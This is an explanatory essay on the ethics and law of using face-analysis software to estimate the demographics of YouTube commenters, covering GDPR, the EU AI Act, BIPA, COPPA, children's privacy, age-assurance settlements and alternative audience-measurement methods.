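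The researcher should tell the ethics board that software will produce new data about each person, which attributes it will estimate, and which companies will receive the pictures. The board needs this information most, and an application that describes the study only as "analysis of public data" omits it.

### Where the picture goes

Downloading a picture creates a copy that remains after the commenter changes or deletes the original. The University of Essex's *Research data and social media* advises researchers to treat the removal of a post as withdrawal of consent, and to check for removals during the study. A researcher who doesn't revisit the accounts after collecting the pictures cannot follow this advice.

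Sending the picture to a commercial service creates another copy, which the researcher does not control. Face++ keeps images indefinitely, so deleting the researcher's own files would not delete the company's copies. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining facial age estimation* that age estimation software can delete the image as soon as it has produced an estimate, and that vendors advertise that they do so. The people who check labels may also be outsiders. Jung and colleagues showed Twitter users' pictures to online workers, who could have saved them.

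Researchers often store more than the picture and the label. Some programs can save the numbers they calculate from a face, and another program may be able to use those numbers to find the same person in other photographs. If researchers keep the numbers with a link to the commenter's channel, their audience data becomes close to a face recognition database.

If researchers run the software on their own computers, no outside company receives the pictures, and the researchers can delete every copy. The people pictured still have not consented, and the rules on which attributes a researcher may infer still apply.

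### What YouTube allows

Programs can request comments from YouTube through its application programming interface (API). YouTube tells developers in its guide not to use the API to estimate the "demographics, or audience composition of a channel or video". They also may not infer a user's race, ethnicity or gender identity without consent. Under YouTube's *Developer Policies*, they must delete or refresh comments and similar public data after 30 days. Developers may not avoid these rules by scraping (copying data directly from the website).

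There are two exceptions to the general rules:

| Access | Who can use it | Estimating commenters' age, gender or race |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API access | Registered developers | Forbidden |
| Derived-metrics policy | Audited analytics companies | Age and race still forbidden |
| Researcher Program | Accepted academics | Unclear, ask YouTube |

In May 2026, YouTube added a derived-metrics policy that lets analytics companies calculate figures such as a "Viewer Sentiment Score", but YouTube still bars them from estimating an audience's age, race and other protected attributes. Advertisers therefore have no permitted way to get a channel's racial mix from the API.

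Academics have more freedom under YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions*, which let accepted researchers create and publish measures that the API does not provide. For example, they may assign "perceived political affiliations" to what users post, as long as they obey the applicable privacy policies. The general rules forbid inferring political affiliation without consent, but the program's terms prevail where the two conflict, so YouTube seems to have relaxed the rule for academics. None of the examples mentions faces, gender or race, however. YouTube says it does not restrict the topics academics can study, but they may use the data only for topics it approved in their application or closely related ones. A researcher should therefore describe the face analysis in the application and get YouTube's answer in writing.

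The program's terms are much clearer about outside services, barring researchers from transferring any of the data to a third party. That appears to rule out Face++, Amazon's service, any AI model that runs on another company's computers, and raters on crowdsourcing sites. Researchers working under these terms therefore need to run their software locally and use members of their own team as checkers.

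### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, began to apply in May 2018, after the 2017 YouTube study. It also binds organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

A profile picture is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, and a face linked to the person's channel nearly always does. The researcher therefore needs a legal ground for every step, beginning with the download. Universities can often rely on a task in the public interest, while companies usually rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against those of the people pictured.

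Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that "allow or confirm" the unique identification of the person. An age label does not identify anyone uniquely, but the list of numbers calculated from a face might if software could match it to another picture. Even then, the GDPR's strict rules for sensitive data cover biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, which is not the purpose of audience estimation.

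Race labels are sensitive because Article 9 of the GDPR restricts data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, however the researcher obtained them. The article does not list age or gender. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites two authorities for applying Article 9 to inferences. The EU's Court of Justice held in a case against Meta (C-252/21) that Article 9 covers processing that can reveal such information, and the European Data Protection Board has said that inferences can themselves be sensitive data. The court added that the information does not have to be correct, so if Face++ labels a white commenter Black, that label is as sensitive as a correct one.

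Article 9 makes an exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public", but people who post their faces may not have made their race public in this sense. The court asks whether the person deliberately chose, with full knowledge, to show the data to an unlimited number of people. A commenter who picked a photograph for another Google service years ago may not have made that choice. Even if they did, they published a photograph, and the researcher added the race label.

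Article 9's research exception is a firmer basis. It allows the use of sensitive data for scientific research under an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned, so the conditions vary between countries. Researchers must collect only the data they need, and use anonymised data whenever that is enough for the purpose. They don't have to notify every commenter if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the notice public. A large study of race will usually also need a formal risk assessment before it starts.

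### The EU's ban on deducing race

In addition to the GDPR's rules, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) bans the use of systems that categorise people individually, based on their biometric data, to deduce or infer their race. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR because, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain, it omits the condition about unique identification. A researcher is therefore not exempt from the ban just because nobody identified the commenters.

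Reporting only totals does not avoid the AI Act's ban either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe attribute estimation as counting demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity, and give it as an example of *individual* categorisation. This makes sense because the software has to label each face before anyone can count the labels. The Future of Privacy Forum instead lists "attribute estimation" as analysis of a group, which would put it outside the ban.

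The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", but it probably doesn't cover race labels in an audience study. Although a folder of profile pictures is arguably such a dataset, the Commission's examples are about balancing the data used to train an algorithm, diagnosing patients and police work, whereas an audience study reports the race labels as its result. The Commission also writes that sorting people by skin colour is not the same as deducing their race. A European researcher should therefore still be able to group pictures by skin type, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, and test whether gender labels are less accurate for darker-skinned women.

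#### The research exemption

The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Face++, Amazon Rekognition and general AI models do not qualify because they have other uses. A free program such as DeepFace is unlikely to qualify either, since anyone can use it for any purpose. Under Recital 25 (reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website), systems outside the exemption remain subject to the Act even when used for research.

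Another exemption covers research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market. It suits a team developing a classifier, but not one using a finished classifier to describe an audience. A team that built a race classifier purely for one scientific study would have a better claim to exemption. Sharing its work could weaken that claim, because even a demonstration on a website can count as an AI system, according to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025).

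The European Commission counts misuse of a tool as use, so a researcher who asks a general AI model for the race of each face probably breaks the EU ban even if the model's maker prohibits such requests. The ban also covers organisations outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

#### Age, gender and the duty to inform

The ban does not cover age or gender. The Commission's draft guidelines also do not class software that estimates them as "high-risk", a label that carries extra obligations, because neither attribute is sensitive under the GDPR. Ethnic origin is harder to classify because the draft treats deducing race as banned and inferring ethnic origin as high-risk, but common sets of labels mix the two, listing "Black" with "Latino" and "Middle Eastern". Renaming a race label "ethnicity" would be a risky way to avoid the ban.

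Age and gender estimates still count as biometric categorisation, and the European Commission says that anyone deploying such a system must inform the people exposed to it. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* defines a deployer as any organisation, or individual acting professionally, that uses an AI system in its own operations, which fits a university. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives examples such as a game that captures a player's expressions and a system that groups visitors by age, where the person is present and can read a notice. It is much less clear how to inform people whose old profile pictures a researcher analyses, and a European team should settle this with its legal office before downloading anything.

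Display names are not biometric data, so guessing gender from them avoids these rules. Yang and colleagues found that adding a picture does little to improve the guess. Guessing race from names would also avoid the ban, but the labels would still be sensitive under the GDPR.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed most high-risk obligations. The timetable for face analysis is now:

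| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on deducing race from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people about biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk obligations, including for inferring ethnic origin | 2 December 2027 |

### The Illinois biometric law

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private organisations to give written notice and get written consent before they collect biometric identifiers. These include scans of face geometry but not photographs themselves. People can sue for $1,000 each, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, so unlawfully scanning the faces of 1,000 Illinois residents could cost at least $1 million.

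The court decision closest to face analysis is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Facebook had calculated "face signatures", strings of numbers, from photographs its users uploaded. Some of the photographs showed people without accounts, and one of them sued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Meta because the signatures could not identify such people. A signature could predict gender, but gender only narrows the possible matches to about half the population, according to the passage quoted in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog. The court did not think age identified anyone either.

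This reasoning suits a program that returns "female, 34" and keeps nothing else. But Benesch, a law firm, notes that the court distinguished data that cannot identify a person from data that could but is not used to do so. The ruling does not protect those who hold the second kind, and a researcher who stores the numbers from each face beside a link to the person's channel may be one of them.

Other courts have also ruled for defendants. A federal court in Illinois dismissed a suit against X because a face scan must identify someone to count as a biometric identifier. The judge asked how a business could otherwise notify the person and obtain consent (Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*). In April 2026 another judge dismissed a case against Northwestern University and a photo-sharing company over pictures taken at events, because the plaintiff had not adequately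 alleged that the company's platform collected biometric identifiers or information (Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026)).

The question may still be open. Ferrero (2025) observes that lower courts have read *Zellmer* narrowly, and thinks it unclear whether defendants' recent wins are a trend. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks over its virtual try-on tool. DiCello Levitt, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the decision in *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026).

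In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, the same court ruled on software that runs locally. Owners of Samsung phones, which group photographs by face, had sued the company, but the Seventh Circuit found no plausible claim that Samsung had gained control over the data on the phones. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) explains that supplying software that processes faces on someone else's device is not collecting or possessing biometric data. The ruling protects the developers of free face software more than the researchers who run it, because the researchers have the data on their own computers.

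### Choices that reduce harm

The simplest safeguard is to collect fewer pictures. If people check every face and label it correctly, a random sample of about 1,070 faces is enough to estimate the share of women to within 3 percentage points. At the 2017 study's coverage for Brazil, that would require downloading about 25,000 profile pictures instead of three million. Software would only have to detect the faces. People would label them, so no AI system would categorise anyone and the AI Act's ban would not apply, although the GDPR still would.

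A study that needs classification software can run it locally. The program can classify each picture, add one to the count for its label, and delete the picture without saving the label. For the validation sample, a team member also labels each picture before the program deletes it, and the program adds one to the matching cell of the confusion matrix. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only these counts. Design-based supervised learning needs a value for each picture, so a researcher who uses it has to keep individual labels longer, under code numbers instead of account names.

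Once the pictures are deleted, nobody can recheck the labels or test a better program on the same faces. A reasonable compromise is to delete most pictures immediately and keep the validation sample in encrypted storage until the analysis is final, if YouTube's terms and the ethics board allow it. The software version, code and counts can stay available permanently.

A public web page can describe the study and let people withdraw for as long as the researcher can still find their data. Before the final analysis, the researcher should drop anyone who has since deleted their comment or picture. The researcher should not publish sample profile pictures, since a reverse image search could lead back to the account. Very small groups should be merged in the published results. If a table shows one Asian woman over 60 among a channel's commenters, anyone who reads the comments may be able to work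 out who she is.

Researchers should also turn off any label they don't need. The 2017 study examined whether advertising reached children, which required age estimates but not the race labels it also used.

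## When the people in the pictures are minors

Using age-estimation software to keep children out of an audience study means analysing the children's faces, which is what the researcher wanted to avoid. Comments don't show the commenters' ages, so the obvious way to find the children is to run the software on every face and discard the ones that look too young.

The filter also misses many children. If the software's age estimates are unbiased and off by 2 years on average, as in the earlier calculation for age 13, discarding every face with an estimate under 13 still leaves 42% of children aged 12.5 in the study. Raising the cut-off to 18 leaves only 1.4% of them, but it also removes 16% of people aged 20.5, which makes the audience look older than it is. If the average error is 5.5 years, a cut-off of 18 keeps 21% of the 12.5-year-olds and removes 36% of the 20.5-year-olds.

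Social media companies complain of the same problem. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts what they may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The journalists Knauth and Jones report that Meta and others say this stops them from collecting the identity documents, biometric information or activity records that would reliably show who is a child. Advocates of stronger protection for children reply that the companies use COPPA to distract from their responsibility for letting children onto their platforms.

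### Ways to avoid analysing children's faces

The simplest option is to exclude channels aimed at children, because this requires no information about individual commenters. YouTube already does much of this by closing comments on videos labeled as made for kids. However, it relies largely on creators to apply the label, and they sometimes leave it off. According to National Law Review, the US government alleged that Disney had failed to label some of its videos and that this let YouTube collect data from viewers under 13 and use it for targeted advertising. Disney agreed to pay $10 million, according to the Justice Department's *Disney Agrees to $10M Civil Penalty and Injunction for Alleged Violations*.

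Children also comment on videos for a general audience. A researcher can exclude channels known from surveys to be popular with children, but that would also exclude MrBeast and much of his adult audience. Choosing channels carefully therefore reduces the number of children in a study but does not eliminate them, and it does not help researchers who study children.

Parental consent through a panel avoids the circularity. The researcher recruits families, a parent gives permission and states the child's age, and the child assents, which under American research rules means actively agreeing to take part rather than just not objecting. But the parents can usually also help establish what the child watches, so the researcher no longer needs the child's face to describe the audience.

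A panel is more useful for testing the software on children's real profile pictures. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 246 pictures. If only 14% of 8-to-12-year-olds with a profile show their face publicly, as in Ofcom's survey, the researcher would need about 1,760 children with profiles to get that many. Some parents would also have to admit that their child has an account despite being under the platform's minimum age, and parents willing to admit this may not be typical.

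The remaining option is to ask an ethics board to waive parental permission and the child's assent. The Common Rule sets conditions that a researcher can address one by one:

- The risk must be minimal. A small sample, software that runs locally and quick deletion all support this.
- The study must be impracticable without the waiver. This is the easiest condition to meet, because the researcher does not know who the parents are, and messaging a suspected child to ask would be more intrusive than the study.
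- The study must need the data in identifiable form. It needs faces, but it can separate them from the account names after the download.
- The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. That is hard to argue if the pictures go to a company that keeps them indefinitely.
- Where appropriate, the researcher must inform people afterwards, which for thousands of strangers probably means a public notice.

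Because the pictures are public, the first condition is easier to meet, but this does little to help meet the others. A board also cannot waive YouTube's terms or the law.

The best approach for a study of adults is probably to exclude channels popular with children and then request a waiver for those who remain. A study of children needs either a panel or a waiver that the board has considered specifically for children.

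### Whom COPPA binds

COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998, applies to operators of commercial websites and online services that are directed to children under 13, and to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from children under 13. Operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing the information. They must also keep it secure, limit how long they hold it, and let parents review and delete it.

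A university researcher who downloads profile pictures from YouTube is not normally an operator under COPPA, because the researcher runs no commercial service and did not collect the pictures from the children. A company that gathers audience data through its own app, or through a tool built into a children's website, is much more likely to be covered. Araújo and colleagues therefore describe the law too broadly when they say it forbids collecting data about anyone under 13 without a parent's consent.

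The law is still a useful guide for researchers, because regulators have had to decide how sensitive each kind of data that face analysis produces is. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, added biometric identifiers to the list of personal information in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), and most operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The category covers any biometric identifier that a program could use to recognise someone, with or without human help, and the rule's examples include facial templates and faceprints.

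Under this rule, a photograph of a child has been personal information since 2013. The list of numbers that software calculates from the face now counts too if someone could use it to recognise the child, even if nobody does. Companies asked the FTC to cover only identifiers actually used for recognition. The FTC refused, partly because companies could then store the data and use it for recognition later.

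An age label is not a biometric identifier. The FTC proposed to include all "data derived from" faces but dropped the phrase because some of that data cannot identify anyone. A label stored with a child's account may still be personal information if the operator derived it from something the child supplied. The FTC left that part of its definition of personal information unchanged, and the only inferences it clearly excluded from the law are those drawn from other sources.

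Companies also asked for exceptions that would have removed the circularity. One wanted permission to collect photographs for estimating visitors' ages, and others wanted an exemption for biometric data that they delete promptly. The FTC granted neither, reasoning that even brief storage creates a risk of theft and that a child's biometric data could identify the child for life.

In February 2026 the FTC issued a policy statement that shields age-verification technology from COPPA enforcement under certain conditions, according to PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million as DOJ moves to vacate its 2019 COPPA* (2026). This protection depends on the platform's purpose being to check ages, which is different from describing an audience.

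### What it means to know that a user is a child

A service for a general audience has no COPPA duties towards a particular child until it actually knows it is collecting that child's information. It must then get a parent's consent or stop collecting it. Because suspicion alone does not create the same duty, companies have a reason not to look too closely at whether their users are children.

How much evidence amounts to knowledge is still in dispute. When state attorneys general sued Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) refused to decide without a trial whether Meta had to comply with COPPA, because the relevant facts were contested. The parties settled days after the trial opened, so the trial did not resolve the question.

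A researcher could alert YouTube to possible underage users by sending it a list of accounts whose faces the software has labelled as under 13. In the earlier example of 1,000 commenters, 95 of the 135 people on that list would be 13 or older. If YouTube closed the listed accounts without further checks, most of the people affected would be teenagers and adults who had broken no rule. Researchers should not report users as underage on the basis of the software's labels alone.

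Researchers should decide before the study starts what they will do if they come across a child in danger, for example an adult making sexual remarks to a child in the comments. Reporting that comment is justified whatever age the software estimates, but a researcher who has already deleted the account name may be unable to report it, so the plan for deleting data needs to allow for reporting.

### The YouTube and TikTok settlements

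In the 2019 case against Google and YouTube, the FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had used cookies to track viewers of children's channels and had shown them targeted advertisements, without telling parents or getting their consent. YouTube maintained that it was a general-audience site, although it had told the toy maker Mattel that it led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11.

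Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, and to create the system that lets channel owners identify videos for children. The case depended on YouTube's knowledge that the channels were aimed at children, so the authorities did not have to establish any viewer's age or analyze faces.

In 2019 the government alleged that many users of Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor, were under 13 and that the company knew this from thousands of parents' complaints. A court ordered it to pay $5.7 million, delete children's data and file sworn compliance reports for ten years. In 2024 the government sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. According to the FTC, the government alleged that TikTok had again collected children's data without parents' consent and had failed to delete it when parents asked. PPC Land reports a further allegation that human reviewers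 spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child.

On 21 August 2026 TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million. DW (2026) quotes the Justice Department's statement that $300 million was due immediately and the other $100 million once a court cancelled the 2019 order. The government argued that TikTok's American business had new owners and better age controls, and that the company would still have to obey COPPA without the order.

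On 21 September the judge refused to cancel the order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that he refused because the government had given him no information about why he should cancel it. Unless a court changes this, the reporting duties run until 2029 and the last $100 million is not due.

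In support of the settlement, a TikTok employee described how the company searches for underage users. Its AI scans biographies, captions, on-screen text, subtitles and direct messages, and people review flagged accounts twice. TikTok says it removes tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts, but PPC Land notes that it did not say how many of the removals are correct or how many children remain. The 2017 YouTube study also lacked these figures.

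Both cases weaken the claim that only face analysis can show that children are on a platform, since the authorities relied on evidence from marketing, complaints and internal practices. But academics cannot demand a company's records as a government can. The best argument for an independent study is that it might give the authorities a reason to request those records.

### Rules for children in Europe, Britain and Brazil

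Most laws that protect children online bind the companies that run services, and only some also bind an outside researcher:

| Rule | Whom it protects | What it requires | Does it bind an outside researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Children, without a single age limit | Extra care with children's data, and a parent's consent below 13 to 16, depending on the country, when an online service relies on consent | Yes, although the rule on parental consent is for online services |
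| Digital Services Act (EU) | Under-18s | No advertising based on profiling of users whom a platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors | No |
| Children's Code (UK) | Under-18s | Online services that children are likely to use must put their interests first and normally switch profiling off | No, but the UK's version of the GDPR does |
| General data protection law (Brazil) | Under-18s, with parental consent provisions for under-12s | Processing must serve the child's best interests | Partly, since purely academic work is exempt from most of it but still needs a legal basis |
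| Law 15.211 of 2025 (Brazil) | Under-18s | Stronger age checks, accounts for under-16s linked to a guardian's, and no profiling for advertising | No |

Under the GDPR, a company can't rely on its legitimate interests if they are outweighed by the interests of the person whose data it uses, particularly if that person is a child. An advertising agency would therefore struggle to justify scanning children's faces. A university relying on the public interest has a stronger case, but it still has to explain why it needs children's data and how it will protect the children.

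The EU's Digital Services Act addresses the circularity by stating that platforms do not have to process additional personal data to work out whether a user is a minor. This protects privacy, but it lets a platform comply with the advertising ban while knowing little about its youngest users.

British regulators have started to punish companies that do not find out whether their users are children. The Information Commissioner's Office fined Reddit £14.47 million and MediaLab, which owns the image site Imgur, £247,590 for failing to protect children's data, PPC Land reports. Reddit's failures included a lack of age checks.

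Brazil's 2025 law, in force since March 2026, is the most relevant to a repeat of the 2017 study. Companies may use data collected for an age check only for that purpose. They also may not build behavioural profiles of minors to target advertising, even from data about groups. An estimate of the share of children in a channel's audience is group data, so a company that used it to aim toy advertisements at children could be breaking the law without identifying any child.

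The wording about groups closely follows General Comment No. 25 (2021), in which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child calls on states to ban the commercial targeting of children based on their actual or inferred characteristics, including group data. The committee also says that digital surveillance of children should not be routine or indiscriminate, and should not take place without the knowledge of the child or, if the child is very young, of a parent.

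The same document also supports the opposing side, because it describes data and research as crucial to understanding how the digital environment affects children, and calls for figures broken down by age, sex and ethnic origin. Researchers can fairly cite it to justify studying children online, but it offers little support for doing so by scanning every available face.

### Whether such a study should go ahead

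The case for a study like the one by Araújo and colleagues is that children cannot protect themselves from advertising they do not recognise, and outsiders know little about how much of it reaches them. Children too young for an account are missing from YouTube's age reports. Parents may not know what their children watch, and a company that earns money from the advertising has little reason to publish how much of it children see. If a study showed that under-13s were watching and saw illegal advertising, regulators could act, and children as a group would benefit.

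The first objection to analysing children's profile pictures is that neither the children nor their parents have agreed to it. A nine-year-old who posts a photograph cannot be expected to foresee that a researcher will analyse it, and the parents cannot refuse because they do not know about the research. The files may also stay in a university's archive long after the study ends. This may matter more for a child than for an adult, because the child might live for decades with a record made before they could understand it.

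Wrong labels matter less when the researcher only uses them to calculate totals, because no decision about a child depends on them. They become harmful when someone uses them to close an account or justify a policy. Correct labels carry a different risk, because a list of channels ranked by their share of children would help a toy company place illegal advertising, as well as helping a regulator find it.

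I don't think these objections rule out every study, because a researcher can design one that reduces most of them, as the previous section described for adults. Publishing results for groups of channels, and giving the channels' names only to the regulator, would make the results less useful to advertisers. The lack of consent remains, so the study must be able to deliver the benefit meant to justify it.

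The 2017 study fails that test. Its purpose was serious, but it had no validation sample, so regulators could not safely rely on its percentages. An ethics board weighs expected benefit against risk, so the lack of validation also weakens the ethical case for the study.

The study also used many more faces than it needed to support its most defensible claim, that some children were commenting. A small random sample could have shown this. If 5% of the faces were children's and careful checkers could recognise half of those as clearly under 13, a sample of 200 faces would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such child, and would include about five on average. At the Brazilian coverage rate, getting 200 faces would mean downloading roughly 4,600 profile pictures, whereas the study tried to collect them from almost three million commenters.

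The checkers would still need evidence that the child, not a parent, wrote the comment. They would not need Face++, and no company would receive the pictures. A study on this scale, with a reasoned waiver, would have been much easier to defend and would have supported its conclusion better.

### Age checks in which the user takes part

Platforms themselves increasingly estimate users' ages from their faces. Roblox, a gaming site that accepts children under 13, requires a video selfie to chat with others but not to play. Roblox says it deletes the video after the check, and some users have complained of wrong results (Fortune, 2026).

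These checks use similar software to an audience study but raise different ethical questions. The user knows about the scan, takes a new picture for it and can refuse, although a child who refuses loses access to the chat. The scan leads to a decision about that user, so an error can shut an adult out or let a child talk to adults, and the user needs a way to challenge the decision. In an audience study, an error changes a total, and the person in the picture never learns of it.

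Meta has introduced a system that falls between an audience study and an age check. According to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*, it scans photos and videos that users have already posted and estimates a broad age range from cues such as height and bone structure. Meta says this is not facial recognition. As in an audience study, users do not pose for a picture or choose which ones the software examines, but the result can affect their accounts, as it can in an age check.

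#### The error limits in Meta's 2026 settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled the states' lawsuit over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. Fifty-one attorneys general joined the agreement, worth up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must assess the age of every user in the participating states and territories, and the agreement limits how often Meta's methods may be wrong.

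The digital rights group EFF (2026) reproduces the clause. Its deadlines run from the day after the judgment, as PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* explains. These are the highest permitted error rates:

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | 27 August 2027 | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 27 August 2027 | 7% | 14% |
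| Meta's own | 27 August 2028 | 5% | 10% |

The limits of 3% and 10% thus apply in full only to methods that Meta buys. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that the limits use "false positive" to mean a missed minor, as NIST's tests do. The rate is the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta wrongly judges to be 18 or over, leaving out users who trick the system. For a study that counts minors, a limit of 3% therefore corresponds to a sensitivity of at least 97%.

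EFF points out that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may wrongly judge to be minors. It only requires a way to appeal. Meta can therefore meet its targets by treating anyone who looks fairly young as a minor. The table shows the effect for software with unbiased, normally distributed errors that average 2 years, if each age within a band is equally common:

| Treated as a minor if the estimate is below | Ages 13 to 15 judged adult | Ages 16 and 17 judged adult | Age 20.5 judged a minor |
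|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | 35% | 16% |
| 20.3 | 1.4% | 10% | 47% |

With a cut-off of 18, this fairly accurate software would fail by a wide margin. Raising the cut-off to 20.3 would meet both limits, but almost half of the 20-year-olds would then have to prove their age or accept a teenager's account restrictions. An audience researcher who used the same cut-off would simply overcount minors.

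New York has set its own error limits in a rule that takes effect in January 2027. According to ComplexDiscovery, they range from 0.1% for children aged 7 and under to 15% for 17-year-olds. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that New York counts inconclusive results as errors, which makes its percentages hard to compare with Meta's. Audience researchers could do the equivalent by reporting how many children's faces the software could not label, as well as how many it labelled wrongly.

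Meta must build a model that predicts which users are under 13. It agreed to do so only because the attorneys general gave up their COPPA claims over the children's data that the model needs. This is another limited way out of the circularity. The attorneys general barred Meta from using the data for advertising and required an independent auditor to check its work.

The agreement also requires Meta to delete the selfies and other material from age checks within a reasonable time. That rule does not cover the result of the check, so the label "teen" or "adult" can stay on the account after the selfie is deleted.

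## Other ways to find out who watches

Researchers can answer many questions about an audience without analysing profile pictures. Most of the alternatives also cover viewers who never comment and so leave no picture or display name to analyse.

| Method | What it measures | Whom it misses | Cost | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel owner's analytics | Age and gender of signed-in viewers | Signed-out viewers, and under-13s as a separate group | Little, if the owner cooperates | The owner's, not the viewers' |
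| Survey | Who says they watch | People who refuse or forget | High for a random sample | Each adult's, and a parent's for a child |
| Diary | Viewing noted down as it happens | Families without time to keep one | More per family than a survey | As for a survey |
| Donated viewing history | Videos played on an account | Signed-out viewing and deleted entries | Recruiting donors and cleaning data | The account holder's, though others may use the account |
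| Digital Services Act request | Data the platform holds | People the platform cannot distinguish | Months of preparation and waiting | Not sought from individual users |
| Filmed panel | Who is in front of the screen | Homes that refuse a camera, and viewing elsewhere | High | Everyone's in the household |

### The platform's own figures

Channel owners can see their audience reports in YouTube Studio, where they are now called "Insights" on desktop computers. Outsiders have to ask the owner for them. *YouTube upgrades Media Kit with new audience demographics* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme can produce a PDF for potential sponsors, and that YouTube added demographic data to it in April 2026. A researcher can request the PDF, but the owners who agree to send it may not be typical.

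According to YouTube, the age report shows which age groups contribute most to a channel's watch time. A group's share of watch time can differ greatly from its share of viewers. If 10 teenagers watch for an hour each and 90 adults watch for ten minutes each, the teenagers are 10% of the viewers but account for 40% of the watch time.

Under-13s have no age band of their own, and those who watch on a parent's account are counted as adults. In *Kids And YouTube* (2014), the analytics company Tubular Labs found that half of the people engaging with videos related to the film *Frozen* were over 25, and took this as a sign that children were watching through their parents' accounts. Some may have been adults who liked the songs, and the figures don't distinguish them from children using a parent's account.

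According to YouTube's *Kids & Teens*, parents can now create a supervised account for a child and switch accounts in the mobile app depending on who is watching. If families do this, fewer children will be counted under a parent's age. However, YouTube does not let supervised children under 13 comment, so those who use only such an account cannot appear in a study of commenters.

In a channel owner's data, the best sign of young children is viewing on YouTube Kids, an app meant for children aged 12 and under. In 2018, YouTube stopped letting owners filter age and gender data by app, but they could still filter watch time that way, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Removes Some Demographics Data From Creator Analytics To Protect Viewer Privacy* (2018). Google still lists YouTube Kids as a separate category for viewing data. If a quarter of a channel's views come from the app, children probably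 account for at least a quarter of its views. This minimum is rough because adults can use the app too, and it measures views rather than people.

### Age estimates from account behaviour

On 13 August 2025 YouTube began estimating the ages of its American users without looking at their faces. A machine-learning model uses signals such as users' searches, the categories of video they watch and the age of the account. YouTube applies the estimate regardless of the birth date the user gave. It has since extended the system to places including Australia, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, and in September 2026 Google announced that it was bringing its age checks to Canada (BNN Bloomberg's *Google to begin using age assurance tech to identify underage accounts* (2026)).

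Users do not have to agree to the estimate. If the model estimates that they are under 18, YouTube stops showing them personalised advertisements and blocks age-restricted videos. Adults can dispute the result with an identity document, a selfie or a credit card, according to Android Authority's *PSA* (2025).

The model only classifies people as over or under 18, so it cannot distinguish a nine-year-old from a 16-year-old. YouTube gives no accuracy figure in its explanation of the system. An error rate for all users would also be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for a children's channel, because the model uses the videos people watch to estimate their age. A father who plays nursery rhymes for his daughter every evening gives his account the viewing history of a child. If the model classifies him as a minor, the channel's audience looks younger partly because of the kind of videos it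 publishes.

The owner's age report has included users estimated to be under 18 since March 2026, but Google does not say which age band it counts them in. If it is the 13–17 band, a channel's report could show a sudden rise in teenagers that March even if no more of them were watching. Australian figures may also change abruptly from December 2025, when under-16s began to lose their accounts and so dropped out of the signed-in data.

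### Surveys and diaries

In a survey, researchers can ask parents about a child's exact age and viewing on any device or account. Common Sense Media's *As Online Videos Dominate Young Kids' Screen Time* (2020) describes a survey of 1,440 American parents of children aged 8 or under, which the polling company Ipsos conducted in February and March 2020. The parents came from a panel recruited by random sampling, so the results can represent the country's families. The children watched online videos for an average of 39 minutes a day, more than twice as long as in 2017, and 34% watched every day. The sampling error on the 34% is about 2.4 percentage points, before adjusting for weighting.

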